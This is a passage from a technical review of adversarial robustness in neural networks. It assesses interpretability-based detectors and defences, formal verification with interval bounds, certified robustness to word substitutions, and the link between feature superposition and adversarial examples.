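Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, tried to detect attacks on VGG-Face, a network that identifies more than 2,500 people from photographs. They reasoned that the network should recognise people by their eyes, noses and mouths, and that an attack must work through other neurons because it leaves those features looking the same. Their detector, AmI, compares the network with a copy in which the neurons tied to facial features have more influence.

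To find the "witness" neurons for noses, for example, the program

- pastes other people's noses onto a face and keeps the neurons whose activations change by more than the median for their layer;
- pastes the original nose onto other faces and keeps the neurons whose activations change by no more than the median;
- selects the neurons that pass both tests, using a majority vote over ten faces.

No layer had more than 19 witnesses for any feature. The single witness in the first layer was the same neuron for both eyes, the nose and the mouth.

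In the altered copy, AmI multiplies each witness's activation v by

1.15 + 1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))

where min is the lowest witness activation in the layer, σ is the standard deviation and β is a setting, 60 by default. A witness three standard deviations above the minimum is thus multiplied by about 1.20. Other neurons shrink if their activations exceed the witnesses' average, but only by about 3% at three standard deviations above it. In the pooling layers, which condense the grids, AmI also trims the edges of the non-witness channels and stretches what remains back to full size. If the network and the altered copy name different people, AmI flags the photograph as an attack.

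Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected an average of 94% of attacked images across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean images. Feature squeezing, which smooths images and reduces their colour depth, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%. None of the seven attacks was designed to evade AmI.

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%. The attack picked a wrong identity at random, altered the photograph until the original network classified it as that identity with high confidence, and checked whether the modified copy of the network gave the same result. If it didn't, the attack tried another identity. This worked for every photograph, with a median of 25 attempts. The L∞ budget was 0.01, about a third of the usual one, because Tao and colleagues had told Carlini that this was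 their intended limit.

The attack alters the photograph without using AmI, then runs the detector on the result to determine whether another attempt is needed. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI may have caught around 97% of single attempts. This is consistent with the 94% figure. But an attacker with a copy of the system can make the failed attempts in private and submit only the one that works. Carlini expected an attack aimed at both networks at once to need far fewer attempts.

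A more general weakness is that the altered copy has the same weights as the original, so an image that fools one can fool the other. Many attacks stop as soon as the wrong answer has the highest score. If the wrong person leads by 0.1 and the alteration reduces that lead by 1, the copy gives a different answer and AmI detects the attack. If the attacker continues until the wrong person leads by 10, both networks give the same answer and AmI misses the attack. AmI may therefore have been detecting images that lay just past a decision boundary, where almost any disturbance would change the answer.

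Some of the original results fit this explanation. Leaving out the witnesses for any one feature changed most detection rates by less than 5 percentage points. Against one attack that pastes a patch onto the photograph, strengthening the witnesses detected only 8% of attacked images on its own, while the weakening step on its own detected 94%. That step includes the trimming and stretching, which probably produced most of the detections, since the formula shrinks activations so little. Tao and colleagues didn't test AmI with randomly chosen witnesses, which would have shown whether the choice of neurons mattered.

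Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, could not reproduce Tao and colleagues' detection rates with β = 60. On the two patch attacks they got 19% and 40%, compared with the reported 97% and 98%. They matched the published figures only by using different values of β, from 8 to 19, for different attacks, which a defender couldn't do in practice without knowing which attack was coming. Detection also varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network.

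With β = 5, AmI detected three images from Carlini's kind of attack that it had missed at the default. It also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images in the experiment that the original network still classified correctly. Ma and Ye treat the three detections as evidence that AmI can work when well tuned, but a detector that flags nearly every image will catch nearly every attack. They also didn't design a new attack against the retuned detector.

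### Training sensitive neurons to be steady

Defences can also change the network itself. Zhang and colleagues, who ranked neurons by activation sensitivity, went on to train a network in which the top-ranked neurons change less under attack. Their method, Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing, minimises

L_adv + λ Σ_l Σ_m ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / d

where L_adv is the adversarial training loss and F is the output grid, with d values, of neuron m in layer l. The sums cover the 10% most sensitive neurons in each chosen layer. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used the last six convolutional layers with λ = 5 and left the earlier layers unchanged. They picked the neurons once, from a normally trained network. Updating the choice after every pass through the data gave almost the same results.

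They also trained versions that steadied random neurons or all neurons in the same layers. NAttack is a black-box attack.

| Neurons steadied | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ PGD | Accuracy under NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 85.1% | 37.4% | 42.6% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% | 43.3% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% | 44.5% |

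The method gained 2.2 points over adversarial training under PGD. On ImageNet the gain was 1.6 points, from 11.4% to 13.0%. Steadying the sensitive neurons did 4.1 points better than steadying random ones. This comparison is more informative about the ranking, because the two versions differ only in which neurons they steady. The comparison with steadying all neurons is less clear because, at the same λ, the sum has ten times as many terms, which makes the penalty much stronger relative to the classification loss. A smaller λ might have suited that version better.

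The defence shows no obvious sign of gradient masking. The trained network has no added component that attacks would need to be adapted to, and the black-box attacks did less damage than PGD, as expected without masking. But Zhang and colleagues used only ten PGD steps and didn't run AutoAttack, so a stronger attack might reduce the gain in robustness.

They report that activation sensitivity fell sharply in the layers they trained, and infer that this made the network more robust. But the penalty has the same scale problem as activation sensitivity, so smaller activations may explain part of the drop.

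### Training for high Δ-values

Suri and Evans hoped to make a network robust by raising the Δ-values in its last hidden layer, without any adversarial training. When they tried to do so directly, the network inflated its logits or shrank its weights. They settled on two simpler penalties:

(λ₁ / k(C − 1)) Σⱼ Σ_{c≠y} |w_{y,j} − w_{c,j}| + (λ₂ / k) Σⱼ |hⱼ(w_{y,j} − w_{c*,j}) / Σᵢ hᵢ|

Here C is the number of classes, y is the true class, c* is a competing class, and each sum over j covers the k neurons with the largest values. The left-hand penalty discourages large differences between a neuron's weights for two classes. Those differences are the denominator of the Δ-value formula, so shrinking them raises the Δ-values. The other penalty stops any one neuron from supplying a large share of the gap between the two logits.

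On CIFAR-10, the resulting VGG-19 classified 92.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.0% for a standard network and 78.3% for one adversarially trained under the L∞ norm. L∞ PGD changed 49.5% of its predictions, compared with 99.9% for the standard network and 50.7% for the adversarially trained one. The network therefore seemed to match adversarial training with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and training took little longer than usual.

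Suri and Evans's own single-neuron attacks cast doubt on this. Attacking four neurons separately changed 56.9% of the network's predictions, and attacking 16 changed 66.9%, both more than PGD changed. On every other CIFAR-10 network they tested, PGD did at least as well as the 16 single-neuron attacks. PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts should not do worse than four single-neuron attacks, so it was probably getting stuck on this network. The network is less robust than the adversarially trained one, since at most a third of its predictions can survive attack.

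They also noticed that adversarial examples made on a standard network often fooled their regularised network, while examples made on the regularised network seldom fooled the standard one. They give no figures, but suspect that the two networks have similar decision boundaries. That would explain why attacks transfer from the standard network to the regularised one, but attacks should then transfer the other way too, especially since a standard network is so easy to fool. Gradient masking explains both results. An attacker can use the standard network's gradients to find images that fool both networks, but the regularised network's gradients are no help in finding such images.

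Large logits are one possible cause. The penalties limit the weights and each neuron's share of the total activation, but not the total itself, so the network can keep the correct class's logit far above the others by making many neurons more active. Suri and Evans found that nearly all of the network's neurons were active. With large logits, the cross-entropy gradient that PGD uses would vanish, but the single-neuron attack would be unaffected because it compares hidden vectors and doesn't use softmax. Running AutoAttack, or PGD on the logits, would test this explanation.

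### Suppressing channels according to a first guess

Other defences change activations while the network classifies an image. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) found that PGD images activate the channels of the last hidden layer more evenly than clean images do, because they also activate channels that clean images of the same class rarely use. Adversarial training returned activations to their normal strength but left some of these rarely used channels active.

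Bai and colleagues' method, CAS, adds a small linear classifier to a hidden layer. This classifier predicts the class from the average activation of each channel. CAS then multiplies each channel by the classifier's weight for that channel and class, using the true class during training and the predicted class at test time, and passes the result to the next layer. Bai and colleagues reported that CAS consistently improved the robustness of existing adversarial training methods.

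The guess is an obvious target. If an attacked cat makes the added classifier guess "dog", CAS strengthens the channels that favour "dog". Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tested this with an attack on the loss

(1/(1 + β)) · (final loss) + (β/(1 + β)) · (average loss of the added classifiers)

and let the attacker choose β, or aim at one added classifier alone. Bai and colleagues had used the same β for the attack as for training. The table shows the results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

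| Target of the PGD-20 attack | Accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| Final output only (β = 0) | 88.45% |
| Final output and added classifiers equally (β = 1) | 52.86% |
| Earlier added classifier only | 45.29% |

The same network without CAS scored 46.62%, so CAS made it slightly less robust. The 88.45% accuracy under attack is higher than the network's 86.73% on clean images, so that attack was clearly following the wrong gradient.

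Yan and colleagues proposed a similar method, CIFS, which weights each channel by its effect on the two most likely classes instead of one. When they used only the most likely class, every image that fooled the added classifiers also fooled the network. With two classes, some images that fooled the added classifiers still got the right final label, because the true class is often in second place. The lowest accuracy over all their choices of β was 48.70% under PGD-100, compared with 44.72% without CIFS.

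Much of CIFS's gain depends on when in training it was measured. Robust accuracy tends to peak partway through adversarial training and then fall as the network overfits, and CIFS reduced the fall. At their peaks, the network with CIFS scored 49.76% and the one without it scored 49.47%. On a larger network, the version without CIFS had the higher peak, 54.17% against 52.03%. Combining CIFS with TRADES also lowered robustness, from 48.83% to 43.65%. These results are better evidence that CIFS limits overfitting than that over-active channels cause adversarial errors.

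### Keeping only the important neurons

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) also relies on a first guess, but it works on networks that are already adversarially trained and requires no further training. It builds on the shift in activation described earlier, from the true class's important neurons to the wrong class's. Averaged over five networks, successful PGD attacks lowered activation in the true class's important neurons by 33% and raised it in the wrong class's by 33%. Failed attacks lowered activation in the true class's neurons even more, by 48%, so the rise in the wrong class's neurons is the better sign of a successful attack.

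Part of this pattern follows from how the paper defines importance. One of its two rankings measures how far a class's logit falls when a neuron is removed. In the last hidden layer, that fall is the neuron's activation times its weight, so an attack that raises the wrong class's logit will usually raise the activations of neurons that rank high for that class. The other ranking takes less computation and uses CLIP-Dissect to match neurons to class names. In two of the five networks, failed attacks raised the activations of neurons important to other classes, a difference hidden by the average over networks.

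The defence classifies each image twice. It first adds a little random noise to the image and takes the network's answer as a guess. It then classifies the original image, keeping only the neurons in the last hidden layer that are most important to the guessed class and setting the rest to zero. On CIFAR-10 it keeps 50 of 512 or 640 neurons. Without the noise, a wrong guess would select the neurons that support it, and the second classification would repeat the error.

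The paper tests the defence with nine attacks and counts an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under all of them. Three attacks target the defended network, and one of these averages gradients over 20 random draws. The other six target the undefended network, because the resulting images may also mislead the first guess. The table gives results for one network with 640 neurons, ranked by removing them in turn.

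| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Noise, random neurons kept | 85.33% | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| No noise, important neurons kept | 85.33% | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Noise, important neurons kept | 85.17% | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Without noise, the defence gains 2.4 points under AutoAttack and nothing under all nine attacks combined. With noise, the paper reports a gain of 1.76 points under all nine, but its detailed results imply a gain of at most 1.2. They give 57.32% accuracy under one of the nine attacks alone, and accuracy under all nine can't be higher than that. Across the other networks and datasets, the reported gains under all nine attacks range from 0.56 to 3 points.

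The defence passes most of the paper's checks for gradient masking. More PGD steps do more damage, a black-box attack does less damage than AutoAttack, and a budget of 32/255 brings accuracy below 1%. But attacks prepared on the undefended network do more damage than attacks prepared on the defended one, a warning sign that CAAA also showed.

The way the defence turns the guess into a mask could explain this. It divides the logits by 0.01 before applying softmax, so a lead of 1.1 becomes 110 and the gradient through the mask vanishes. The gradient then gives attacks on the defended network little information about how to change the guess. The six attacks on the undefended network target the guess, but the attacker prepares them without noise, so the defence's noise may undo some of them. A stronger test would attack the undefended network while averaging over that noise. Because the gain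 under all nine attacks disappears without noise, such an attack might remove most of the remaining gain.

### From a defence back to the measurement

A defence can fail even if the measurement behind it is right. Tao and colleagues checked their witness neurons by training a small classifier to tell from the neurons' activations whether a photograph contained a given feature. On photographs from VGG-Face's own dataset, it was right at least 93.5% of the time for each of the four features, and it did better than a classifier that used a whole late layer of the network. The witnesses therefore probably carry information about eyes, noses and mouths. AmI failed because it also depended on the assumption that attacked images can't produce the same answer once those neurons are given more weight.

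A defence may also work for reasons unrelated to the neurons it targets. For example, an extra penalty may reduce overfitting, or noise may disrupt an attack that wasn't designed to handle it. The best check is to build the same defence around random neurons and run new attacks against both versions. Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing and the 2024 defence both include such a comparison, and in both the chosen neurons did better than random ones, which suggests that their rankings contain some information about robustness.

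Adversarial training alone left Zhang and colleagues' VGG-16 wrong on 62.6% of attacked images. Adding a penalty to steady the most sensitive neurons reduced this to 60.4%, removing about one error in 28. If those neurons were the main cause of the errors, the penalty should have removed far more, although a better method of steadying them might do more.

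## Bounds on neuron values and what they prove

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and neuron coverage reflects only the inputs tested. Bounding a neuron's value can yield a guarantee, because the resulting interval is certain to contain that value for every input within the budget. If such intervals imply that the correct class always has the largest logit, no attack within the budget can succeed.

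### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation computes these intervals layer by layer. Under an L∞ budget, each input number lies within ε of its clean value. To find the smallest sum a neuron can receive, take the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative one. The largest sum uses the opposite ends:

lower = W⁺ · l + W⁻ · u + b

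upper = W⁺ · u + W⁻ · l + b

Here l and u are the bounds from the previous layer, W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ contains the negative ones, and b is the neuron's constant. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

Take an image of two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.4), and a network with two neurons and two logits:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z_cat = A, z_dog = 2B

| | Clean value | Interval at ε = 0.05 | Interval at ε = 0.12 |
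|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| A before ReLU | 1.0 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.76 to 1.24 |
| B before ReLU | 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | −0.04 to 0.44 |
| z_cat | 1.0 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.76 to 1.24 |
| z_dog | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.88 |

At ε = 0.05, "cat" scores at least 0.90 and "dog" at most 0.60, which certifies the prediction. At ε = 0.12, "cat" might score as little as 0.76 and "dog" as much as 0.88, so the intervals don't certify it.

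No attack works at ε = 0.12, though. "Cat" scores 0.76 only if x₁ is 0.48, and "dog" scores 0.88 only if x₁ is 0.72. Interval propagation bounds each neuron separately even though the two share their inputs, so it combines values that can't occur together. It certifies only budgets below 0.1, but the first adversarial examples appear just above 0.15.

The error tends to grow with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) replaced tighter bounds with plain intervals in parts of some MNIST classifiers. The output bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

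### Stable and unstable neurons

For a given image and budget, a ReLU neuron is stable if it is on for every allowed input or off for every allowed input. Otherwise it is unstable. In the example, A is stable at both budgets, while B is stable at ε = 0.05 and unstable at ε = 0.12. Unlike activation sensitivity and Δ-values, stability doesn't depend on scale, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number doesn't change the signs of its bounds.

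If every neuron is stable, the network is linear within the budget, and a verifier can calculate the worst case exactly. At ε = 0.05 both neurons are on, so the margin of "cat" over "dog" is

(x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂ − x₁

which is at least 3 × 0.35 − 0.65 = 0.40. The intervals guaranteed only 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. An unstable neuron prevents this shortcut because no single linear formula describes it. For an exact answer at ε = 0.12, the verifier has to consider two cases:

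- if B is on, the margin is 3x₂ − x₁, which is at least 0.12;
- if B is off, "dog" scores 0 and "cat" scores at least 0.76.

The margin is positive in both, so the prediction is safe after all. With U unstable neurons there can be 2^U cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that each neuron stabilised by tighter bounds halves the worst-case number of cases, so stabilising ten divides it by 1,024. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

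Verifiers therefore try cheaper bounds first. A method called CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If p is the neuron's value before the ReLU and its bounds are l < 0 < u, the upper line is

u(p − l)/(u − l).

Because the lines are functions of the original pixels, CROWN keeps track of inputs that neurons share. For B at ε = 0.12, it gives a minimum margin of 0.12, the exact answer, without considering two cases. In a large network, the gaps between the lines add up and the bounds may be too loose. The verifier then picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases, and computes new bounds for each. As *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains, the chosen neuron is linear in each case, so its approximation error disappears. This procedure, called branch and bound,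 reaches a definite answer given enough time.

### Training for stable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to have fewer unstable neurons. They added a term for each neuron to the adversarial training loss:

−tanh(1 + l · u)

where l and u are the neuron's bounds before the ReLU. For bounds of 2 and 3 the term is close to −1, and for bounds of −2 and 3 it is close to +1. Minimising the loss therefore pushes both bounds to the same side of zero.

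On MNIST with ε = 0.1, training with a strong version of the term left 16% as many unstable neurons as training without it and made verification 65 times faster. Clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. A weaker version reduced accuracy less and cut average verification time from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds per image.

The table compares networks trained with and without the stability term, at settings chosen for each dataset and budget. Each network had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons, and an exact verifier was limited to 120 seconds per image.

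| Dataset and budget | Stability term | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | no | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | yes | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | no | 97.75% | 91.64% | 77.99% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | yes | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | no | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

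The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. On CIFAR-10, the share of images proved robust nearly tripled, even though the network became less accurate on clean images and under PGD. The term made robustness easier to prove, but these results don't show that it made the network more robust.

Both kinds of network also benefited from having fewer weights. For an MNIST network with adversarial training alone, the verifier proved only 19 of the first 100 images robust, given an hour for each. After Xiao and colleagues penalised large weights and removed tiny ones, it proved 89.13% of the test images robust within the two-minute limit.

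### The size of network that verifiers can handle

In 2018, Huang, Kroening and colleagues, in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, reported that verification methods either worked only on small networks or gave approximate answers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the current state. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN-type bounds with branch and bound. These are some of its results:

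| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the problems allow only one pixel to change. The shares in the other rows aren't robust accuracies, because the proposers removed images that were too easy to verify. For the transformers, they also removed images that PGD could attack. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but almost none of these problems has a known adversarial example that could reveal a false proof. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

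The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the number of unstable neurons also depends on the perturbation budget and the training. The competition included problems from networks trained with interval bounds to make them easier to certify. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, one of these networks classified 57.19% of clean images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 35.49% of all test images robust. It reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per image on only 1.34%, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%, and loose bounds explain little of the low score. The best RobustBench model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same budget, but without a proof. Training a network to be provably robust still lowers its accuracy a great deal.

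Memory is another constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which took 26.8 GB on a single graphics processor. Splitting the calculation between two processors halved the memory each one needed. In branch and bound, the adjustable slopes that the verifier stores for each neuron took up the most memory, more than the network's weights.

### Certifying against word substitutions

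For text, the budget can be a list of allowed replacements for each word. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker replace every word with any of up to eight similar words, if the replacement is plausible under a language model. The median IMDB review then has 10³¹ versions, far too many to test one by one.

Interval propagation can cover all the allowed word replacements at once. For each word, Jia and colleagues drew a box around the vectors of its allowed replacements, using the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. Suppose the choices are "good" (0.5, 0.2), "great" (0.7, 0.1) and "fine" (0.4, 0.4). The box then runs from 0.4 to 0.7 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. It also contains points such as (0.7, 0.4) that match none of the three words, so the bounds may be looser than necessary.

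To tighten the bounds, Jia and colleagues trained the network to minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on its worst-case loss. They also trained a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that the boxes fit better. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
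| With randomly substituted words | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the worst-case bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The last network's robust accuracy on these reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, an unusually narrow range. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas the attack took more than three hours. The drawback was a fall in clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

Interval bounds don't carry over easily to deep language models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found them too loose to certify BERT at all. Its own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. *S-GBT* (2026), which limits how much a model's gradient can vary, reports 90.7% certified accuracy on the Yahoo dataset. These figures are comparable only if the methods allow the same substitutions.

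*CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models by randomised smoothing, which needs no bounds on neurons. The basic idea is to classify many copies of a text, each keeping a random s of its n words, and take a vote. If an attacker changes d words, the chance that a copy keeps none of them is

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With 100 words, 10 kept and 2 changed, this is about 0.81. The attack can therefore affect at most 19% of the copies, and a class with 75% of the vote keeps at least 56%. This protects the vote, but not the model's answer to the full text. In practice, the guarantee is also statistical, because the vote comes from a sample of copies.

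Another approach is to certify a small classifier that takes its input from a language model. In the 2026 competition, a benchmark called safeNLP used classifiers with 128 hidden neurons that read sentence vectors from a version of BERT. For each problem, a verifier had to prove or disprove that the classifier gave the right label everywhere in a box around the vectors of several rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and disproving 662. But a point that disproves the claim may not be the vector of any real sentence, and a proof may not cover a new rewording, because its vector could be outside the box.

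### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate applies to one input and one precisely defined set of changes. A proof that 1,000 test images are robust at ε = 8/255 does not cover any other image, or rotations of those 1,000. A certificate also shows only that the prediction stays the same, which is undesirable if an allowed change alters the correct label. This could happen in text with the lists of similar words used by Jia and colleagues, where chains of neighbours connect "good" to "bad" and "excellent" to "terrible". The researchers limited the risk by allowing each original word to be replaced only once.

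A verifier can fail to certify a prediction even when no attack exists, as the two-pixel example showed at ε = 0.12. Only a complete search or an actual adversarial example can determine whether there is an attack. Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The organisers penalised even α,β-CROWN for one, on a benchmark designed to hide adversarial examples. The proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, which can change the prediction when two logits are almost equal.

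Bounds also don't show what a neuron represents. Neuron B would have the same interval whether the difference between its two pixels marked the edge of an ear or a scratch on the lens. But bounds can help test a proposed description. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounded the attention weights of two GPT-2 heads that earlier researchers had described as detecting repeated words. For a very small change to the embedding vectors, the bounds proved that one head's most-attended token stayed the same in all 60 test sentences. They proved this for the other head in only one sentence. The change was far smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, so neither result covers replacing a word.

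## Features spread across many neurons and their link to adversarial examples

Bounds, like most of the other measurements so far, examine one neuron at a time. A network can also represent a feature as a direction across many neurons, with no single neuron dedicated to it. In superposition, these directions overlap, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap.

### How features interfere

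Suppose each feature in a layer has its own direction vᵢ, a list of numbers with length 1. If feature i is active by an amount aᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum

h = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The reading is feature j's own activation plus interference, which is the sum of every other feature's activation weighted by its overlap with feature j. Features with perpendicular directions don't interfere. A layer of m neurons can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so representing more than m features in superposition causes some interference.

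For example, a network can store five features in two neurons by arranging their directions as a regular pentagon. Each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, each neighbouring feature has a reading of 0.31 even though it is absent. Adding a small negative constant and then applying a ReLU removes this false reading. This works when features are sparse, meaning few are active at once, as is often the case on ordinary inputs.

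An attacker can greatly change the reading of one feature by making small changes to many features that overlap it. Suppose 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can change each feature, including the target, by up to 0.1. Raising the target adds 0.1 to its reading, and raising the other 50 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the reading rises by 0.6. If some of the overlaps are negative, the attacker lowers those features instead. The arithmetic is the same as for the two-pixel classifier, where the attack reduced the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Superposition could explain why the weights on unrelated features aren't zero.

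The gain depends on which norm limits the attack. With an L2 budget of 0.1 to divide among all 51 features, the best attack raises the reading by 0.1 × √(1 + 50 × 0.1²), only about 0.12. The attacker in this example also changes features directly, whereas a real attacker changes pixels or words and may not be able to produce the best combination of feature changes.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles.

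### Changing superposition in toy models

The idea that interference might cause adversarial examples goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. The column has a length of about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of all the squared entries of W, called the squared Frobenius norm, therefore roughly counts the represented features. Dividing by the number of hidden units m gives

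features per dimension = ‖W‖²_F / m

and any value above 1 implies superposition. The pentagon scores 5/2 = 2.5.

The networks represented more features when the features were sparser. Elhage and colleagues then looked for the input change that most increased the reconstruction error, limiting its L2 norm to 10% of the average input's. Vulnerability to this attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gradient descent often failed to find the attack because ReLUs that were nearly always at zero masked the gradients, so the researchers calculated it from the weight matrix W instead. They were reluctant to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

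Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments and argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying how often each feature was active from 100% of inputs down to 10%. Networks with more superposition were again more vulnerable. Using Elhage and colleagues' attack, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability.

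Their printed formula for features per dimension divides by n, the number of features, which must be a misprint. If there are 100 features and a network represents 40 of them in 20 hidden units, it has 2 features per dimension, but the printed formula gives 0.4. Even a network that represented all 100 would score only about 1, so the measure could hardly ever detect superposition.

Changing the sparsity changes the input data as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should have made the sparse networks look more robust, not less. As an exception to the trend, vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. A likely reason is that each feature then overlaps only one other, and the overlap is negative. Raising one feature of a pair can't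 create a false reading for the other, because the ReLU replaces negative readings with zero.

Gorton and Lewis then ran the reverse experiment, changing robustness and measuring superposition. Networks trained on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs became less vulnerable and represented fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, adversarial training halved the average interference. But many of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

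### Estimating superposition in real networks

In a toy model the researcher chooses the features, but nobody has a full list of the features in an image classifier. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder of this kind takes a layer's activations h and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), ĥ = W_dec z

where z is a much longer list than h. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero, either by penalising their total or by allowing only the k largest to be nonzero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction.

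Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately, whether they were allowed 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. Gorton and Lewis infer that the more robust classifiers had less superposition, because an autoencoder has more to model when a layer holds more features.

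The paper describes the classifiers as ResNet-18s but gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which are the widths of ResNet-50. The stages of ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Either the name or the widths must be wrong, so it isn't clear which network the result applies to.

A more serious problem is that reconstruction error can fall without any change in superposition. Suppose one layer's activations vary equally along 10 perpendicular directions, all active at once, and another's vary in the same way along 100. Neither layer has any interference. An autoencoder that has learned these directions but can use only 8 at a time misses 20% of the variation in the first layer and 92% in the second. Adversarial training may make activations vary along fewer directions, which would be unsurprising because robust classifiers are also less accurate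 on clean images. This could explain the lower error, though Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis besides reduced superposition. They rescaled each network's activations, which controls for their size but not for the number of directions in which they vary.

A different measure gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the activation was divided among them. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number of features is

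F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

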